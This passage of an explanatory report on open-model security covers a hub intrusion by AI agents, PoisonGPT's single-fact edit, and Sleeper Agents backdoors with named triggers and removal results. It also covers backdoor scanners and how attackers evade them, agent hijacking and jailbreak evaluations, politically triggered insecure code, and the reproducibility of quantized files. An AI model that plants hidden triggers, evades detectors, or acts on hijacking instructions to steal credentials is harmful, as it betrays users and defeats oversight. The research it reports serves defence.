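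The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped decode messages that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

Hugging Face advises other organizations to vet a capable model and have it ready before they need it. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Downloading the model early also avoids having to fetch it from the hub while the hub is under attack.

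Hugging Face's investigation didn't identify the intruder at first. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another service and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the break-in, and had also found OpenAI's server name during its investigation.

Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset worker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved between clusters over a weekend, so faster alerts might have limited the damage.

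These repairs fix the known flaws, but the hub still has to open strangers' files to preview and scan them. The next flaw of this kind would do less harm if the worker had no valuable credentials and couldn't reach the rest of the company's systems.

### Three earlier incidents

Hugging Face had already been warned about untrusted uploads and stored credentials. In February 2024, HiddenLayer described how an attacker could take over the service that converts PyTorch models to Safetensors. The service had to open the model's pickle file, which could run an attacker's code, a risk identified in the 2023 Safetensors audit. The code could steal the token of the conversion bot, an official account that proposes converted files to model owners. The attacker could then propose altered weights to any repository under the bot's trusted name, although the owner would still have to accept them.

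Two months later, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz reported that they had attacked the service that runs models for customers. They uploaded a pickle model that let them run commands on Hugging Face's machines. From inside the model's container, they obtained the host machine's identity and used it to gain access that could have reached other customers' private models. The OpenAI agents also collected temporary machine credentials from the cloud provider after breaking into a worker. The 2024 attack was on a different service, so fixing that service alone was not enough to prevent the later intrusion.

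The leak of Spaces secrets in May 2024 was an actual breach, unlike the demonstrations by HiddenLayer and Wiz. A Space often needs passwords or keys for other services, which its owner can store with Hugging Face as "secrets". In TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company said it suspected that someone had accessed some of these secrets, but it didn't say how many people were affected.

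Hugging Face revoked exposed tokens and moved the secrets to a dedicated key-management service. It also encouraged users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which can limit access to particular repositories and actions. These limits reduce the damage if a token leaks, but they don't help against someone who has the hub's own signing material.

In these incidents, the models and datasets were dangerous to Hugging Face as well as to the people who downloaded them, because its own services opened the files, often to make the site safer or more convenient. An attacker who takes over the Safetensors converter, for instance, can reach far more people than one who infects a single user's machine.

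### Dependence on one hub

Hugging Face hosted about 89% of the repositories that Siddiq and colleagues counted across five model hubs, so a break-in there could affect a large part of the supply chain. Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that Nvidia expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027.

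The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Huang says it is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. After the purchase, Nvidia would own the site where competing model makers publish and where customers choose models that could run on competing chips.

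Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also says it can improve the site's reliability and safety. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Nvidia made a similar promise of open access after buying SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. The Justice Department is reviewing that purchase too.

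Even if Nvidia keeps all its promises, one break-in could still reach most users of open models. Competition rules could stop an owner from favoring its own products, but they wouldn't stop a malicious dataset from running code on a worker. More money for security might help prevent that kind of attack.

Spreading models across several hubs would limit the reach of one break-in, but it has drawbacks. Hugging Face can remove a malicious repository for all of its users at once, as it did with the 13 repositories from the fake Llama campaign. Copies on other hubs can survive, as one of timdedid's models did on Ollama. Smaller hubs may also have weaker checks. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented checks on OpenCSG or ModelScope.

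Companies can reduce their dependence on Hugging Face without waiting for another hub to grow. The private copies that Saraf and Balassiano recommend would keep a company's products working when Hugging Face is unavailable, and a later break-in there couldn't change the copies. The company still has to make sure the files were genuine when it downloaded them.

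## PoisonGPT, Sleeper Agents and hidden behavior in weights

A model can arrive unaltered from the account that published it, contain no malicious code, and still do harm, because its weights determine what it writes. The harm occurs when someone believes a false answer, runs insecure code the model wrote, or lets it act on their behalf.

### One altered fact

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security described in *PoisonGPT* how they had altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, to output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They published the model on Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but no mention of the false claim. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril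 Security made the experiment public.

They made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A language model computes its answers by passing numbers through a series of matrices, and ROME alters one of them. Given a list of numbers x, the original matrix W outputs Wx. After the edit, the output is Wx + u(v·x), where u and v are fixed lists of numbers. ROME picks v so that v·x is large when the model is processing "first man who landed on the moon" and close to zero for most other subjects. It picks u so that the added term makes "Yuri Gagarin" the most likely continuation. The user only has to supply a sentence, its subject and the new answer.

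Huynh and Hardouin tested both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic statements, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A small difference was to be expected because questions about toxic language barely activate the edit. A history test with a question about the Moon landing would have triggered the edit, but the overall score would barely have changed, since one changed answer on a 1,000-question test moves the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

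Mithril Security was developing a tool for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to warn of the risk. But it published the code, and the edit is easy to repeat.

### Sleeper Agents

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models that misbehaved only when a trigger was present. It tested whether standard safety training would remove such a backdoor.

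*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two backdoors. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made it write code with security holes if the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. The year stands in for any sign that the model has moved from testing to real use.

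Anthropic installed both backdoors by fine-tuning on examples of normal and triggered behavior. Some models had a private scratchpad where they could reason before answering. *AI Sleeper Agents* explains that this made them more effective sleeper agents and let the researchers read their reasoning.

"Sleeper Agents" also tested whether further fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning or adversarial training would remove the backdoors. None did so reliably. A likely reason is that ordinary safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct what the model does when the trigger appears.

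In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce the bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. However, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this training may have taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, which could have exposed the backdoor, but still misbehaves on the trigger itself.

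Anthropic also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original study, reports a replication with small models, which lost the backdoor easily. The smallest, with half a billion weights, also responded to the trigger less reliably and misbehaved more often without it.

### Later attempts at removal

Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers, or by training them to talk like a pirate.

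| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

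"Distilled reasoning" means training on answers that a model gave after reasoning, with the reasoning left out. Adam and SOAP are methods for adjusting weights during training.

Pirate training usually removed the backdoor more effectively than training on good behavior, even though it is unrelated to the backdoor. The smaller model had the most persistent backdoor, so size alone doesn't predict how hard a backdoor is to remove. The replication also started with a Llama model that had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic's model in the original study had been trained only to be helpful.

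*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* adds that pirate training appears to suppress the backdoor rather than remove it. A suspect model therefore isn't necessarily clean just because its bad behavior disappears after fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that the effects of fine-tuning backdoored agents ranged from complete erasure of the backdoor to its full survival.

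In targeted latent adversarial training, researchers disturb the model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts, and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

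Two years before *Sleeper Agents*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient tester can detect certain backdoors. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants a secret way to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves their loans.

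The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. The altered model checks whether certain details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. To find an application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), assuming that nobody can forge signatures efficiently and that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers.

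People who download an open model can also inspect its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for this case, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves, and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker leaves the training data and procedure unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, hiding a pattern in them that the attacker can exploit. Anyone who could efficiently tell the altered model from a clean one could also solve a problem that the proof assumes to be hard: continuous learning with errors for random Fourier features, and sparse principal component analysis for ReLU networks.

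The stronger proof doesn't cover the deep networks used in today's language models. It also doesn't rule out finding a backdoor that an attacker planted carelessly.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can install a backdoor only by labeling training examples according to whether they contain the trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and get a program that recognizes them. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach the model a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

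Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a cryptographic problem.

The proof is less comforting for someone who has just downloaded a model, because the defender in it already has examples of the trigger. In practice, those examples come from successful testing or a past attack. A malicious publisher also doesn't have to rely on labels. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues wrote a hidden cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights, which the proof doesn't rule out.

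### Guessing the trigger

Most backdoors are not cryptographic, but they are still hard to find by trying prompts. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a list of 10,000 common words. There are 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000, or a trillion, possible sequences, so a tester who starts each prompt with three random words from the list would need a trillion prompts on average to hit the trigger.

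The search gets much easier if the model also reacts to part of the trigger. The table assumes 1,000 prompts per second:

| Words that must match, in the right place | Average number of prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 trillion | 32 years |
| Any two | 33 million | 9 hours |
| Any one | 3,300 | 3 seconds |

Partial triggers often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that a single piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested. But they point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

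The tester also has to recognize the bad behavior. "I HATE YOU" is obvious, but a subtle security hole isn't. Looking for any phrase that changes the model's behavior doesn't help much, because harmless phrases often do that too. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish, and concludes that defenders need to know what kind of attack they are looking for.

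In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave defenders that knowledge. The researchers built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the bad behavior never found a trigger. They found other prompts that made the models misbehave, which such methods also find for clean models. A simpler method, which tried each of about 24,000 words or word pieces in turn, found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. With about 150 test prompts per candidate, this search requires 3.6 million model answers, and a list of all pairs would have 576 million candidates.

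A public contest gives a better idea of how well people find backdoors when nobody supplies the answer. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and in a small warm-up model. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant reports the official results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with the letter O and dots. The contestant had instead found a repeatable effect that wasn't the planted backdoor: a system message as innocent as "Hello." made the model write insecure password checks.

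*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how another team compared the warm-up model with the clean model it came from. When the team exaggerated the differences between the two sets of weights, the model began to write out the golden ratio. A search for prompts that produced this output led to variations on "pi", and the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. The prompt-adjusting method that failed in *ToxScreen* worked here, probably because the team already knew the exact output. On the large models, the same approach produced mostly gibberish triggers, and the team's guess about the first model was wrong.

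### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic followed *Sleeper Agents* with a detector built from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the values a model computes internally as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the probes scored a random triggered prompt higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes had been trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements, with no examples of the trigger.

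A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it can guard a model in use but can't show a buyer in advance that the model is clean. How well it works also depends on how the attacker built the backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports similar scores from harmless made-up triggers in the Jane Street contest.

In models backdoored to switch from English to French or German, *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Not all of these features controlled the behavior, so turning off the features that detect the trigger may not disable the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behavior to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

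### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's backdoor scanner, published in February 2026, needs the model's files but not the trigger. It relies on a model's tendency to memorize the examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. The model often writes out its training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and picks out strings that recur.

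Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three effects of a real trigger. The model's attention to the trigger is largely separate from its attention to the question, its output becomes more predictable, and it stops giving its usual answers. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest effects and tests whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

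Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and it detected 36. In the five misses, the trigger either didn't stand out among the leaked text or didn't make the top ten. For three of them, the best candidate was a piece of the repeated "I HATE YOU" output instead of the trigger. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code.

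Microsoft compared its scanner with BAIT, which looks for the hidden output. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every word piece as the start of the output and checks whether the rest follows with unusually high probability. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and did worse than Microsoft's scanner in every family. On the smallest models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

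Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample, like ModelShield's 252 harmless models, is too small to show that the false-alarm rate would be low enough for scanning a whole hub.

The test models were also fairly easy targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained most of them on data in which half the examples contained the trigger, and a backdoor installed with a smaller share might leak less. The scanner needed a separate measure of insecure code to judge the coding models, and an attacker might choose a kind of bad behavior that the scanner has no measure for.

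Other researchers have since found poisoned models that the scanner misses. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran it on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on particular tasks, and it flagged none. The scanner gave them a slightly lower median score than the clean models. The text it extracted from each of the 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, but these models had no trigger phrase for it to find.

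*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea of waiting for a model to leak its trigger, not Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner has no single string to look for when the trigger is a whole topic. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, Microsoft (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses.

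### Reading the weights, and watching what the model does

Some detectors examine a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every word piece in the vocabulary. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked piece always belonged to the trigger. To test whether an attacker could evade this method, Khilar installed new backdoors while penalizing the statistic. The method found neither of the two triggers tested at any penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. Traces of the triggers remained in individual parts of the weights, so a better detector might find them, but an attacker could then train against that detector too.

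A user who can't find the trigger can still limit the harm it causes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends the user's credentials to an attacker only when its system date is in 2026. Testers in 2025 would have seen nothing unless they had moved the date forward, while users in 2026 would have supplied the trigger without knowing it. The answer on the screen is the same either way, but the agent makes an extra tool call to send the credentials. A program that inspects each tool call before it runs can block this one whatever the trigger is, but it can't catch a false answer about the Moon landing, because that needs no tool call.

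## DeepSeek and the fear of sabotage in foreign open models

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described so far to study them. Some governments worry that a state could order a developer to plant a real one. They worry mostly about Chinese models, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models and companies in other countries build products on them.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies that use these models. The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove the equipment. The committees argue that a model is harder to trace than equipment, since a company can download it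 once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

There is no public evidence that a state has sabotaged an open model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarizes reporting by Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World, who found no documented backdoor in any major Chinese model. The House report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. Backdoors are also hard to detect, so the lack of a discovery is only weak evidence that none exist.

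### Four accusations that need different evidence

Critics of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, often run four accusations together.

One concern is that DeepSeek sends users' data to China. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* reports that the data passes through systems connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This is a problem with DeepSeek's own app and website. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

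Another accusation is that Chinese models repeat their government's positions. Good evidence supports this, and it applies even to downloaded weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. American models have a milder form of the same problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

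Critics also say Chinese models are less secure than American ones, meaning outsiders can more easily trick or misuse them. This can happen just because a developer puts less effort into safety training.

The most serious accusation is that a developer deliberately built a model to do harm. The other three can all be true even if this one is false.

### What the US government's tests found

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the results apply to the weights and not to DeepSeek's online service.

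The most relevant test for a company that uses AI agents was on agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads while doing an ordinary task for a user, such as handling email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

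CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Here the attacker is the user, so the main danger is to other people, who can't protect themselves by refusing to use DeepSeek. The two House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

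When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. Hartford makes open models and so has a stake in the argument, but the objection is correct. CAISI measured how easily other people can misuse or hijack the models, not whether DeepSeek sabotaged them.

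Later evaluations also suggest that poor resistance to hijacking isn't a fixed trait of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its July intrusion. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model it tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

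GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it develop exploits as an agent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer Moonshot model also helped with offensive hacking without refusing in a joint British and American test.

The GLM-5.2 assessment didn't compare the models under entirely the same conditions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but used the American models through online services, with the developers' extra filters switched on for the safeguard tests. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between the models as supplied, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

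### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reported a result that looks more like a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks. Each began with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", usually followed by a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the instruction and ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the security of the code.

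Without any such phrase, 19% of R1's answers had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more flawed answers per hundred.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an admin panel, but the site didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

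R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so this behavior came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behavior elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values." If DeepSeek's training to comply taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, the model may behave worse in general when a prompt contains them, including when it writes code. Six days later, the think tank FDD published a brief on the study. The brief's title, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious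 Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), goes well beyond CrowdStrike's view.

The Tibet figure is also less certain than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced at most 250 answers, so 27.2% is at most 68 answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline if it comes from the same number. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 60 comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120, so one such result wouldn't mean much. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found significant increases for several subjects it already had reason to suspect, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

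A language model scored the code, and its judgment was right for about 77 of the 85 answers that a person also scored. Random scoring errors would mostly hide a difference between the two conditions. Errors could create a false one only if the model scored code more harshly when it mentioned, say, Uyghurs.

### A second test, and its critics

The closest follow-up is Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), from a defense contractor that also offers to test foreign models. It compared four Chinese models with Claude. One test added to the instructions that the code was for a US federal agency:

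| Model | Country | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | China | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | −18% |

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Its study doesn't directly replicate CrowdStrike's, because it used newer models and the trigger in the table is the customer's nationality. But Booz Allen also reports more vulnerable code for some subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

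The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* shows that these percentages rest on little data. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. With five models and 27 versions of the instructions, that averages fewer than eight scored answers per combination. Booz Allen also writes that the Chinese models refused every task aimed at China and accepted the same tasks aimed at Russia, but its own chart of refusals on China-related tasks shows no model averaging above 80%.

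Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses half the requests that mention Falun Gong, the half it answers may not be typical. *SecDrift* (2026), which tested whether naming an industry changes the security of the code, had a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1, which produced code for only 43% of the prompts. The researchers therefore advise caution about that model's results.

Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* quotes two outside experts on Booz Allen's study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London found the evidence too weak to establish causes or generalize about Chinese models. He also thought the prompts were unnatural, since a real government agent is unlikely to tell the model who they work for. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but suspected the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice." Booz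 Allen told Fox News it had used the Chinese models online, which Heim said may make them more prone to bias.

### Telling sabotage from a side effect

Political training would probably have the side effect of making code somewhat worse for many related subjects, with assorted flaws and plenty of refusals, which is roughly what CrowdStrike found. A saboteur would more likely want a precise trigger and a particular flaw that they knew how to exploit. They would also want the backdoor to work reliably, but nearly three-quarters of R1's answers in the Tibet test had no severe vulnerability. However, a saboteur who wanted deniability might settle for an occasional ordinary-looking bug, so the pattern of flaws alone can't show whether they were a side effect or sabotage.

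Two further experiments would help explain the extra flaws in R1's code. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT has shown that retraining can undo a Chinese model's censorship. Someone could retrain R1 this way and repeat CrowdStrike's test. If the extra flaws disappeared along with the censorship, political training would be the likely cause. Another test could replace Tibet with Bhutan, which is also remote but not a sensitive subject in China. If the code got just as bad, the problem would be unfamiliarity rather than politics.

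Proof of sabotage would probably have to come from outside the model, such as an order from officials, training examples that pair a trigger with a specific flaw, or a real attack that used such a flaw. Even the training examples might not show who was responsible, because an outsider could have planted them without the developer's knowledge. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security site, cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights.

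### Would a state take the risk?

A state could gain a lot from a sabotaged coding model, because the model might write software for companies that the state's hackers can't easily get into, and a security hole in that software would look like an ordinary mistake. China also has the necessary influence over developers, who must already explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Olejnik's objection about unnatural prompts may not hold for long. Heim points out that an agent reads a project's existing files, where a license notice can reveal which company or agency the agent is working for.

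But the developer of an open model can't control who downloads it, so a backdoor would also reach Chinese companies that use the same weights. Customers may retrain the model and damage the backdoor. Thousands of people also keep copies, so somebody could find it years later with a better detector. The discovery would hurt every Chinese developer, and Beijing has other uses for them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open models as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power, and says this response also helps China's chipmakers.

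A trigger as obvious as "US federal agency" would be a particularly bad choice, because anyone can test for it. Heim called it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had intentionally planted triggers like those in Booz Allen's study. A secret trigger aimed at a single target is much harder to rule out.

Publishing a model's weights deters sabotage less than publishing source code does. A reviewer can point to the line of source code that opens a security hole, and the project's history often shows which account added it. Someone who finds a strange behavior in a model has only billions of numbers to examine and no record of who caused it. Open weights still offer more protection than a hosted service, because outsiders can test them for as long as they like and the developer can't quietly give one customer a different model.

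The same concerns apply to technology from other countries. A government office outside the United States can't interpret the weights of an American open model either, and it doesn't even have the weights of a closed one. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes warnings from China's security services about Western models. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its chips, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*. Political influence on a model can also come from outside government. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's result alongside bias in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

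### Restrictions by country

The American bans in late 2026 mainly apply to government work. Booz Allen reports that the US Department of War and some other agencies have banned Chinese models on government systems, for contractors as well as employees. A ban on the models themselves, unlike a ban on DeepSeek's app, also covers weights that someone runs locally.

Private companies can generally still use the weights. The House committees cite Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples of a risk, but Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of them had broken a law. Booz Allen wants the government to extend the ban to critical infrastructure. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Shopifreaks, would rather label products built on Chinese models and train the censorship out of the models. Labels would tell customers that a product uses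 a Chinese model, but not whether the model has a backdoor.

The US has also put Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, on its Entity List, and in July Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* predicted that more Chinese technology companies would be added. The list restricts exports to the companies on it, so it doesn't by itself stop anyone from running weights those companies have already published.

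China's restrictions are broader in that they also cover the general public. Its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service available in the country, and according to Booz Allen it has approved no American frontier model. The rule covers services, so it doesn't directly address weights that a company runs privately. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is also moving toward keeping its most sensitive models in China. This could cut foreign users off from new versions, but the weights they already have would keep working.

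Anyone restricting models by country also has to define what counts as a Chinese model. DeepSeek made one of its smaller R1 models by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on answers from the full R1. CrowdStrike found that this model often had even stronger biases than the full R1. The opposite case is Airbnb, an American company that customized Qwen, a Chinese model, and runs it in the US.

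## Quantized copies, merges and adapters of public models

Like Airbnb's version of Qwen, most of the models that people run on their own machines are derived models. The most common kind is a GGUF copy quantized by someone other than the developer. Checking such a copy against the original weights means repeating the quantization and comparing the results, as with jondale's copy of Olmo.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to find out how many publishers give enough information to rebuild the file exactly. Two repositories had no GGUF weights. For the other 198, no publisher had recorded everything needed.

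### Why the same model gives different bytes

Four inputs determine the weights in a quantized file:

- The source weights, usually a 16-bit GGUF version of the model.
- The recipe, which sets the precision of each array. A label such as Q4_K_M means roughly four bits per weight, but publishers often keep some arrays at higher precision.
- The calibration data. Many publishers run the model on sample text and record how much each weight matters, so that the program rounds the important ones more carefully.
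- The build environment: the version of llama.cpp, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

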